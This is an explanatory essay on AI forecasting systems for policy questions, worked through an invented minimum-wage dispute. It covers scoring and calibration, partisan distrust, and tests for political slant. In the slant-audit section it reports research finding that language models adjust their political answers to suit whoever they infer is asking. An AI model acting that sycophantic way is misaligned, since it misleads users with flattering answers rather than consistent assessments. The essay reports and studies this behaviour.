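# Making AI Policy Forecasts Credible to People Who Distrust the Forecaster

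## What an AI policy forecast is and how it is scored

A policy forecast is a probability, or a range of values, for a measurable outcome that bears on a public decision, such as the chance that a region's unemployment will pass 6% by the end of next year or the likely cost of a new subsidy. Finance ministries, central banks and campaign groups have published such forecasts for decades. Programs built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take a question in plain words, search the web and return a probability within minutes. The best of them are about as accurate as strong human forecasters. In the latest comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat the ten best programs by a margin too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But when these forecasts are used in a political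 dispute, some readers will suspect that the program, or the company that runs it, is biased towards the other side.

### An invented dispute over the minimum wage

The dispute in this example and all its figures are invented. A state legislature is debating a bill that would raise the minimum wage from $12 an hour to $14 in January 2028 and to $16 in July 2029. Supporters think restaurants and bars can absorb the cost, while opponents think those businesses will cut jobs. A company asks its AI forecasting system whether employment in the state's restaurants and bars, as measured by the official series, will be at least 2% lower in December 2028 than in December 2027.

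The system puts the chance of a 2% fall at 30% if the bill passes and 20% if it does not. Each of these is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of an outcome given that the state adopts, or does not adopt, a stated policy. If the bill passes, supporters put that chance at 20%, and opponents put it at 60%.

The official series is "Food Services and Drinking Places", which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for each state. The *All Employees* series for New Jersey in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, shows an average of 286,100 such jobs in 2025, so a 2% fall there would mean about 5,700 jobs. Comparing one December with the next avoids the seasonal swing in restaurant work. The window ends before the second increase takes effect, so the question tests only the increase from $12 to $14.

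### How a system arrives at a number

The forecasting company Cassi AI had the top system in July 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described the company's method in January in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, and the July system kept broadly the same design.

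Cassi's program first breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries. For the restaurant question, these might cover what happened to restaurant jobs after similar rises elsewhere, how many of the state's workers earn less than $14, and whether the industry was already shrinking. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested this step separately on 500 questions. Adding three to five researched sub-questions to each cut the average Brier score, a measure of error explained below, from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap.

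Next the program fetches current pages through a search service and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. An LLM has no information from after its training ended, so without search it would lack last month's job figures. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Its error fell from 0.123 without search to 0.114 when the model chose its own queries and followed up on the results.

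Several models then each use the evidence to make a forecast. In the run that Bastani and colleagues described, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another LLM reads their written reasoning and gives the final probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform, where people bet on or vote for an outcome, Cassi also compares its answer with the platform's current figure. If the two are far apart, an LLM can revise the answer. This check improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

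A bill in one state's legislature will rarely have its own prediction market, so a policy forecast usually has to be made without a market price. A system's general results may therefore not show how well it forecasts policy. On ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system had an error of 0.075 when it could see the market price and 0.085 when it could not. They warn that access to prices can hide real differences in skill, especially when one extrapolates to subjects that have no market.

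xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave its model the question and some search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which the LLM searches for up to ten steps. After each search, it updates a probability, a list of evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. The system then combines five independent runs. On one question that Murphy traces in detail, all five runs began at 50%, but their searches found different material and their estimates diverged until the standard deviation between them was 20 percentage points.

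Nearly every serious system runs more than once because of that scatter. A single run can miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen), and LLMs have some randomness built in. Researchers haven't settled how best to combine the runs. Alur and colleagues found that an LLM that simply weighed up all the forecasts did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a "supervisor" that looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them. Murphy tried a version of that approach on different questions and found that it did worse than the plain average.

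The last adjustment is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which moves forecasts away from 50%. In Alur and colleagues' tests, LLMs gave forecasts that were too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. Newer models may need the correction less, since Cassi does without it and Murphy saw no clear overall gain from it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

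The whole process is quick and cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander asked a commercial system whether colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to return a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%. In the wage dispute, the 30% depends on someone's choice of models, search service, filter and rule for combining runs, and an opponent who doubts the company can look for bias in each of those choices.

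### Resolution criteria, the Brier score and calibration

A forecast can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, which are the rule, data source and date that decide whether the event happened. Good criteria leave no room for argument afterwards. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give the example of a question posed on July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 provides the answer. The words "first estimate" matter because statistical offices revise their figures, and a later figure could give a different answer.

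Even careful writers produce some questions that cannot be resolved. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. When an expert checked 100 questions written by their own system, three had no valid answer. One of the three was worded properly, but a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data.

Once the outcome is known, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

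(*p* − *o*)²

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the bill passes, the three forecasts in the wage dispute would score as follows.

| Forecaster | Chance of a 2% fall if the bill passes | Score if the fall happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
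| AI system | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Supporters | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Opponents | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The opponents have the best score if employment falls by 2% or more, and the supporters do otherwise. The AI system comes second either way because its forecast lies between theirs. Any advantage it has would appear only in its average score over many questions. If the true chance on each were 30%, the system would average 0.21, the supporters 0.22 and the opponents 0.30. The 0.01 gap between the system and the supporters is too small to detect from one December's figures.

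The Brier score has a property that makes it useful among people who distrust each other, which is that exaggeration costs points. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by announcing what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. If the opponents privately believed 30% and announced 60% to alarm voters, they would add a penalty of 0.09 to their expected score. The penalty only deters people who care about their score, and a campaign might accept it to win a vote.

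A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a good Brier score does not prove good calibration. For example, a forecaster could be very good at separating likely events from unlikely ones but overconfident, giving 99% to events that happen 90% of the time and 1% to events that happen 10% of the time. The average Brier score would be about 0.098, which is excellent, but a legislator who relied on the 1% forecasts would face ten times the stated risk.

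A forecaster can also be well calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the question set that Bosse and colleagues built, 29% of the answers were yes, so someone who answered 29% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the same questions. Slight miscalibration worsened its score by 0.013, but its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improved it by 0.085. A policy audience needs both qualities, and it needs calibration most when it uses the probability to weigh a policy's harms against its benefits, as when a legislator asks whether a 30% risk of job losses is worth a raise for the workers who keep their jobs.

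### Why policy is harder to score than sport

Tennis forecasts are easy to score because matches finish within a day, the winner is undisputed, and each season has hundreds of matches. Policy questions lack most of these advantages.

The first obstacle is time. The legislature has to vote before January 2028, but the December 2028 figure will not appear until 2029, and the effect of the full rise to $16 will take longer still. Some questions take so long to resolve that everyone involved will have lost interest. The one about colds is due to resolve in 2040 but may never do so, because the United States does not routinely count colds. Judging the forecaster is also slow, because Bosse and colleagues note that telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes outcomes from many questions. Each question yields a single yes or no, and no state raises its minimum wage often enough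 to supply that many.

Scoring a forecast also requires deciding what to measure, and competent people can reach very different results, as they did for California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that after one year employment was 3% lower than it would have been without the law in one official data set and 1.5% lower in another. After two years it was about 3.5% lower in both. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, ran 32 variations of the analysis on the same two data sets. For every 10% rise in wages, the results ranged from a 2.9% loss of jobs to a 2.6% gain. A Berkeley study covered by Fortune (2026) used job postings, payment records and phone locations instead, and found no loss of jobs.

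The invented question avoids this dispute because it is about a published count, which both camps can look up without a model of what would have happened otherwise. The count does not isolate the effect of the law, though. A recession could push employment down 2% with the minimum wage still at $12, which is why the system gives a 20% chance even if the bill fails.

Published job counts can change after their release. Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its monthly survey estimates to match the fuller counts in employers' unemployment insurance records, which changes the previous 21 months of unadjusted state data. On that schedule, the early 2029 revision would change every month from April 2027 to December 2028, including both Decembers in the question. The average revision across states was 0.7% for March 2025, according to the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary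 Benchmark (State and Area)*. That figure covers all employment, and the revision for a single industry in a single state could easily be larger. Revisions of this size are enough to turn a yes into a no when the threshold is 2%, and the company's question does not specify which release counts. The Bureau can also stop publishing a series, as it did with about 900 detailed state and local series when it released its January 2026 data.

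The last difficulty is that the forecast depends on a decision. The state will either pass the bill or not, so only one of the system's two forecasts can ever be scored. If the bill fails, the supporters' 20% and the opponents' 60% can't be scored either. The gap between the system's two forecasts, 30% and 20%, also doesn't by itself measure the law's effect, because the circumstances in which a bill passes may affect jobs too. Conditional questions like these also seem harder for AI systems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. A good record on elections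 and interest rates is therefore weaker support for the 30% than it looks.

### Accuracy and credibility

Accuracy is how well a forecast's numbers match events, while credibility is whether people believe them, which can depend on rank, reputation or a shared cause. A forecast can have either without the other. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from well-regarded political and economic experts in the 1980s and found them barely better than chance. Forecasters with a good record can also be disbelieved. Alexander, who had complained that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, asked two of them about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, a cause Alexander supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and Alexander dismissed the answers as outside what such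 systems are good at. That may have been right, since the question was very different from the ones on which the systems had proved themselves. But an opponent of the minimum-wage bill can dismiss the 30% on the same grounds, and has a further motive if the company seems to favor the bill. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are less open to persuasion by an LLM they think is politically biased. Better accuracy alone will not win over opponents, because they cannot see it in the number. Polish and reputation might win them over, but would work equally well for a wrong number. The company needs a way of earning belief that a bad forecaster could not easily copy.

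## Find out why the audience distrusts the forecaster

An opponent of the minimum-wage bill can reject the system's 30% forecast for three reasons. They may think the system can't forecast restaurant jobs. They may think it can, but that the company or the people who trained the model favor the bill and have tilted the number. Or they may doubt the number whoever published it, because it is half the risk opponents have been describing to legislators. Supporters can have the same reasons, and 30% hurts their case too because they put the chance at 20%.

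| Reason for rejecting the forecast | What could help | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The source seems incompetent | A full record of scored forecasts on similar questions | Promises of neutrality |
| The source seems biased | Giving opponents and outsiders control over the choices the company could slant | Higher accuracy alone, or a general disclaimer |
| The conclusion is unwelcome | Agreeing on the question before anyone sees a number, and keeping the forecast apart from any verdict on the bill | More evidence about the system |

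A company that misunderstands why its audience distrusts it will waste its effort. Accuracy scores don't reassure people who think the company rigged this particular number, and an audit by both parties won't persuade people who think nobody can forecast jobs a year ahead. A person can also have several reasons for distrust and may not know which matters most.

### When distrust is reasonable

Some distrust is justified. If the company sells forecasts to a restaurant workers' union that backs the bill, it gains when legislators believe a low number. It could produce one by trying several versions of its system and publishing the result the union likes.

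A short calculation shows how far a sensible opponent should move in that situation. The figures are invented, except that the opponent starts at 60%, as in the dispute. Suppose an honest system gives a low forecast, such as 30%, in 80% of the cases where employment holds up and in 40% of the cases where it falls by 2% or more. The opponent's starting odds of a fall are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An opponent who is sure the company is honest multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.8 and gets 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Now let *r* be the chance, in the opponent's mind, that the company would publish a low number whatever its system found. The odds of a fall after a low forecast become

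1.5 × [*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*)] / [*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*)]

The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with those for a much better system that produces a low forecast in 90% of the cases where employment holds up and only 20% of the cases where it falls.

| Opponent's suspicion (*r*) | Belief after a low forecast, original system | Belief after a low forecast, better system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 25% |
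| 50% | 54% | 49% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The more accurate system moves a trusting opponent 18 points further than the original system does, but it moves an opponent who sees a 50% chance that the forecast is slanted only 5 points further. Cutting that suspicion to 25% would move the second opponent just as far with the original system, without the large gain in accuracy. An opponent who is certain the forecast is slanted should ignore it completely, however good the technology is.

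The same reasoning explains why people give weight to statements against the speaker's interest. If a company that seems to favor the bill publishes a high forecast, a slant in favor of the bill can't explain it, so *r* drops out of the formula and everyone can give that forecast full weight. It doesn't prove that the company's next forecast is honest, though, because a company could publish a forecast against its interest on a minor bill to gain trust for one on a major bill.

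Even a company with no client in the policy dispute gains from being believed, because it sells forecasts. That is a good reason to discount its claims about its own accuracy, but a weaker reason to think it has biased a particular forecast in one direction.

### Doubts about competence

People can doubt AI forecasts even when politics isn't involved. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 UK adults by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. In the survey, 87.7% felt confident in weather forecasts from physics-based simulation and 49.4% in forecasts from machine learning. The shares who felt "very confident" were 30% and 11%. Weather forecasts don't favor any political party, so the gap probably reflects doubts about accuracy. Edward Pope, who led the research, said forecasters need to demonstrate the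 value of the new methods openly, which is the right remedy for this kind of doubt.

People have the same doubt about economic forecasts from human experts. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) designed an experiment to separate this doubt from worries about motives. In November 2020 they asked a nearly representative sample of 3,000 Americans whether unemployment and inflation would each rise or fall in the next official figures. A correct answer could earn $10. They then asked some participants whether they would change their answer if at least 90% of a group of economists had predicted the opposite. The economists, who worked at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund, were answering the same question for themselves under the same incentives, so they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

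Only 24% of participants would switch their answer on unemployment to match a 90% majority of economists, and 34% would on inflation. A 60% majority of economists persuaded almost as many, 21% on unemployment and 28% on inflation. When the majority consisted of other participants of about the same age, between 14% and 16% switched. Overconfidence explains little of this reluctance. Even among people whose confidence in their own answer was below the median, only 30% would follow the 90% majority of economists on unemployment and 41% on inflation.

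Near-unanimity among economists had little extra effect, so people seem to have accepted or dismissed them as a group without weighing how strongly they agreed. Some of the doubt may be justified, since Tetlock's experts had a poor record and it is hard to predict whether a monthly figure will rise or fall. Even a company that proved its honesty would still meet many people who think no one can do what it claims to do.

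Politics affected even these answers. More people would follow economists on inflation, then a dull technical subject, than on unemployment, which bore on the Trump administration's record. Among Democrats under about 40 with a college degree, 48% would follow economists on inflation and 40% on unemployment. Among older Republicans without a degree, the figures were 18% and 12%, and on unemployment this group was no more willing to follow economists than to follow random people of their own age.

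### Accusations of bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested how an accusation of bias affects an LLM's ability to persuade. They preregistered their main hypothesis. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade the person of the economists' view without making up evidence.

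People were randomly split into four equal groups, which saw different things before the conversation. One group saw only a waiting screen. Another read an even-handed warning that AI systems cannot be perfectly neutral. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. The last group read a similar warning along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed.

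Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28% of the model's effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning without Altman removed 23%. Full reversals, in which people dropped the belief completely or switched to the economists' statement, fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The even-handed caution made no detectable difference. A standing notice that AI may be biased therefore seems to do a publisher little harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would counter a specific accusation.

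DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no significant difference in the warning's effect between Republicans and Democrats, strong and weak partisans, or people with more and less trust in AI, so a company can't count on its existing supporters to dismiss an attack.

To see how people resisted, the researchers had an LLM compare pairs of conversation transcripts and pick the one in which the human argued more. They turned those comparisons into a score for each person. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than people who had seen none, and there was little sign that they had become dismissive or stopped trying. Their arguments are useful to a forecaster because they include objections that the company can test.

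The strongest warning affected more than the belief under discussion. Participants who saw it were less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations, and trusted chatbots slightly less. They also gave less support to members of Congress and other policymakers using AI to learn about policy, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the same holds in a state legislature, a well-aimed accusation could make it politically awkward for members to cite the 30%.

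Both versions of the strongest warning used true facts. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. An accuser can use true facts like these to allege bias toward either party, but they are almost no evidence of whether a given forecast is slanted. Testing the model's answers would provide much better evidence.

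The experiment is a limited guide to forecasts. It involved one short conversation with one model, which argued about settled economics rather than giving a probability for a future event. Even after the strongest warning, 72% of the persuasive effect remained. But a real campaign would repeat the charge many times, and a forecast usually reaches people as a bare number, with no chance for the system to respond.

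Human experts similarly lose credibility when they reveal their politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists whose social media posts, based on real ones, showed differing political views. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. For moderates, the losses were 9% and 7%. Most of the loss came from participants on the other side. Democrats, for example, rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but rated Republican scientists lower. The main results held in a new sample of 2,000.

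In another test with economists' profiles, sharing politically charged research lowered an economist's credibility among some readers who disliked its message, even if the economist had not declared a side. The company could therefore gain a political reputation without endorsing anything. If it published forecasts only when they helped the bill, opponents would conclude that it supported the bill.

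People don't treat AI as a neutral outsider, either. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts and asked half of them which post in each pair was more trustworthy. The same headline could appear under Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictional outlet called "AI News", whose stories supposedly involved no human. Participants picked posts from outlets on their own side 64% of the time, from "AI News" 41% of the time and from the other side's outlets 40% of the time. The pattern was the same for abortion and immigration as for less divisive subjects (veterans and infrastructure), and it held even among people who trusted AI in general.

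"AI News" may have done poorly partly because nobody had heard of the brand. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because Zoizner and colleagues also varied the byline, and naming a human author instead of AI raised a post's chance of being the more trusted one by 11 percentage points.

### Political likeness and demonstrated accuracy

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people still care about a forecaster's politics when they can watch it being right. The task was unrelated to politics. Participants had to decide whether colored shapes were "blaps", an invented category. The researchers had assigned the label at random, so participants could not learn a rule and were right about half the time.

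Between shapes, participants gave their views on political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four sources. They believed the sources were earlier participants, but the sources were computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than chance. Participants saw 20 shape answers from each source and were told whether each was correct.

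They then classified 120 new shapes. For each one they chose which of two sources to consult, and they expected a bonus for good performance. If they had been indifferent, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. The table gives the results of the experiment and a replication with new participants.

| Source | Share of choices | Share in replication | Competence rating (0–100) | Rating in replication |
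|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Politically opposed, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Politically opposed, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Demonstrated accuracy helped in the first experiment, where the two accurate sources drew 57% of the choices and the two that were guessing drew 43%. But political likeness mattered more, with the two like-minded sources drawing 63% and the two opposed ones 37%. Participants even chose a like-minded source that was guessing more often than an opposed source that was right 80% of the time (30% to 24%). That difference was barely significant, and the smaller one in the replication (27% to 23%) was not significant (p = 0.11), but the overall advantage of like-minded sources held up in both experiments.

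This seems to be because participants rated the like-minded guesser as better at classifying shapes than the opposed expert, a difference that was significant both times. They had seen the evidence and misread it. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one respect spreads to others. An opponent of the wage bill may therefore sincerely call the company's system inaccurate when the real objection is that the company seems to be on the other side. Separating the three reasons for rejecting a forecast requires an experiment, since people's own explanations can mislead.

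The results were more encouraging once participants had chosen a source. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time if it was the opposed expert and 57% if it was the like-minded guesser. In the replication, the rates were 52% and 45%. These rates cover only trials on which participants had picked that source, but they suggest that the larger obstacle is getting people to consult a capable opponent.

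The experiments were small, with 97 and 101 people in the main stage, and the way participants were selected probably favored a political effect. Only people who correctly identified which sources shared their politics went on to the choosing stage, and more than a third of those who began dropped out at that point. Most audiences have a vaguer idea of a forecaster's politics. However, participants saw immediate, undisputed feedback on every answer, which is far better evidence than a policy forecaster can usually offer.

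### Unwelcome conclusions

People also judge a forecast by whether they like what it predicts. *When polls disagree* describes a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample before the 2016 US presidential election. Participants found polls more credible when their preferred candidate was ahead. The bias shrank when the polls visibly differed in quality, especially among less-educated participants. This suggests that clear signs of quality can reduce the bias when readers have something to compare.

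People's trust in a source can have little to do with the source itself, as opinions of the US central bank show. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2024) analyzed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2023 on confidence in the Federal Reserve's chair. Supporters of the president's party were about 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. In separate data from the University of Michigan, Democrats had less trust than Republicans during Trump's first term, and the reverse was true under Biden, though both presidents appointed the same chair, Jerome Powell.

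Binder and colleagues then asked whether trust explains why partisans' expectations differ. In the Michigan data, people who opposed the president's party expected inflation over the next year to be about 2.3 points higher than the president's supporters did. Adjusting for confidence in the Federal Reserve reduced the gap only to 2.1 points. The data are correlational, and many people may not connect inflation with the central bank. Still, if the company earned the trust of every skeptic in the wage dispute, much of the gap between 20% and 60% might remain, because the two camps have other reasons for their numbers.

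The company can make its number easier to accept by publishing it separately from its position on the bill. Supporters and opponents can both accept the 30% and still disagree about whether the raise is worth that risk. If the forecast appears in a press release that calls the bill safe, accepting the number means conceding the argument.

### Evidence that AI can cross party lines

Some experiments point the other way. For *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some participants also saw labels from Ground News, a service that rates news by political leaning, and others saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate. The Ground News labels raised participants' accuracy ratings when a headline matched their politics, but participants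 discounted the labels when it didn't. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all moved their ratings up or down with ChatGPT's assessment, to a similar degree.

The comparison is imperfect, because a label for political leaning and a verdict on accuracy are different kinds of information. The effect of ChatGPT's verdicts also still depended somewhat on whether the headline suited the reader's politics. Most important, nobody had told these participants that ChatGPT was biased against them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model also persuaded people in both parties when they had seen no warning, and most of those people had no strong opinion about its politics. An AI forecaster may start with some trust from people in both parties, which it can lose quickly once it is accused of bias.

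The AI's role may also matter. Participants in Hoq and colleagues' experiment used ChatGPT to check other people's headlines, whereas "AI News" was the author. People might accept an AI more readily as a checker than as an author. A policy forecast combines some of both roles, and no experiment here shows which one the public will see.

AI can also change how a message from the other side sounds. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet, and showed conservatives a mix of originals and rewrites. In the first of two preregistered experiments, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism", and conservatives' trust did not change significantly. In the second, the model could rephrase the whole headline. For example, it changed a flat statement that a policy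 was a license to discriminate into a report that some people saw it that way. With these rewrites, conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Liberals, the outlet's own audience, also trusted the rewrites slightly more. The gains were largest among people with little trust in the media.

A third of a point is a modest gain, and the deeper rewrites may have changed facts as well as tone. When independent conservative raters compared originals and rewrites side by side, 38% of their judgments were that a factual claim had changed. A company can use this approach for the text around a forecast, but it must not change the probability or the resolution criteria. Rewording may soften an unwelcome conclusion, but it gives no reason to think that the company is honest, and people who suspect slant could see careful wording as more of it.

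Feroz and Kunst also had LLMs simulate the participants, matching their ages, genders, races and attitudes. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that the word swaps would work, but real conservatives barely noticed them, so a company that wants to know how opponents will react has to ask real opponents.

### A diagnostic survey

The company can run its own version of these experiments before spending money on a remedy. It needs supporters, opponents and undecided voters as participants, and it should analyze each group separately.

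1. Before anyone sees a forecast, ask each person: "If the bill passes, what is the chance, from 0 to 100, that restaurant and bar employment in the state will be at least 2% lower in December 2028 than in December 2027?"
2. Present a forecast as a supposition, so that nobody has to be deceived. Vary two things at random, the source and the number, which makes four versions.
3. Ask for the person's estimate again, then the questions in the table below.

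In the four versions, the source is either the company's AI system or economists the group is likely to see as on its side. These could be economists at the state's restaurant association for opponents and at a restaurant workers' union for supporters. For undecided voters, the economists could be a university team with no position on the bill. The number is either the actual 30% or a figure the group would welcome, which is 60% for opponents and 20% for supporters. Undecided voters can get 20% or 60% at random in place of the welcome figure.

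| What the question tests | Question | Answers | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | How competent is this source at forecasting job numbers? | 0 (very incompetent) to 100 (very competent) | Marks and colleagues |
| Openness | Would you change your own estimate if at least 90% of independent forecasters disagreed with it? | Yes or no | Agranov and colleagues |
| Reaction to the conclusion | I would be open to considering this forecast. | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Feroz and Kunst |
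| Use in the legislature | To what extent should state legislators use AI tools for information on policies outside their expertise? | Five points, from not at all to a great deal | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| Political likeness | How similar do you think this source's political views are to yours? | 0 (not at all) to 100 (exactly) | Marks and colleagues |
| Bias | Is this source strongly for the bill, weakly for it, neutral, weakly against it or strongly against it? | One of the five | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
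| Interest | Who, if anyone, gains if people believe this forecast? | In the person's own words | New |

The questions about likeness, bias and interest come last because they could plant the suspicion they are meant to measure.

Randomly varying the source and the number provides most of the diagnosis. If opponents move toward 30% when it comes from the restaurant association's economists but not when it comes from the company, the source is the problem. Their answers about competence and bias then help show why they distrust it, though low competence ratings from people who also see the source as an opponent may be a halo effect. If opponents reject 30% from both sources and accept 60% from either, they dislike the conclusion. If they don't move toward any number from any source, they probably doubt that this can be forecast at all, and the first thing to show them is a record of past forecasts.

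The survey has to be large enough to detect such differences. DiGiuseppe and Robison aimed for 500 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be large for this kind of work, takes about 130 people per version for a simple comparison of averages. Testing four versions in each of three camps would therefore take roughly 1,560 people.

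Someone outside the company should separately read the answers about who stands to benefit. If many people name the same beneficiary, they may be right. A company whose client has a stake in the bill should give up the client or let someone else make the forecast.

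## Test the forecaster for political slant, with auditors from both sides

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* showed in an experiment that accusing an AI system of political bias makes it less persuasive. Opponents of the wage bill would say that the company's system leans toward the bill's supporters, and that an unbiased system would have put the chance of a 2% fall well above 30%. The company should test that claim before it publishes the forecast.

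### Why opinions are a poor guide

A model can express political opinions and still forecast without slant. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) found that LLMs evaluating economic policies gave more weight to low unemployment and low inequality than to strong growth or low government debt. A model like that might endorse the minimum-wage bill and still forecast restaurant jobs accurately, as an economist who works for a union can. Over many questions, a slanted forecaster gives too high a probability to outcomes that help one side's argument and too low a probability to outcomes that help the other's.

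Most research on political bias in LLMs measures opinions, and the results depend on who asks. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three standard sets of political questions. All six leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

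Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe this person, they usually suggested a researcher or pollster. The left lean in ordinary audits may therefore arise partly because the models adjust their answers to suit an academic they assume is asking.

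A model's measured slant also depends on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models on two sets of Swiss political questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models' answers agreed most with those of the Social Democrats and the Greens. On real proposals from national ballots, their answers shifted toward the positions of center and center-right parties.

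Both results suggest a simple check. The company can put the restaurant question to its system once with no information about the asker, once as if from a restaurant owner and once as if from a union organizer. The three probabilities should be the same apart from random variation. If they aren't, the company must at least keep its clients' names out of the prompts.

### Swap the names

The next test changes only a party's name. An auditor might ask for the chance that restaurant employment falls by 2% in the year after a Democratic governor signs a $2 increase in the minimum wage, then ask the same about a Republican governor. Since the law is identical, the two forecasts should be almost the same. The test doesn't work for a question such as "What will unemployment be if the Democrats win?", because the parties would pursue different policies and an honest forecaster could give different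 answers.

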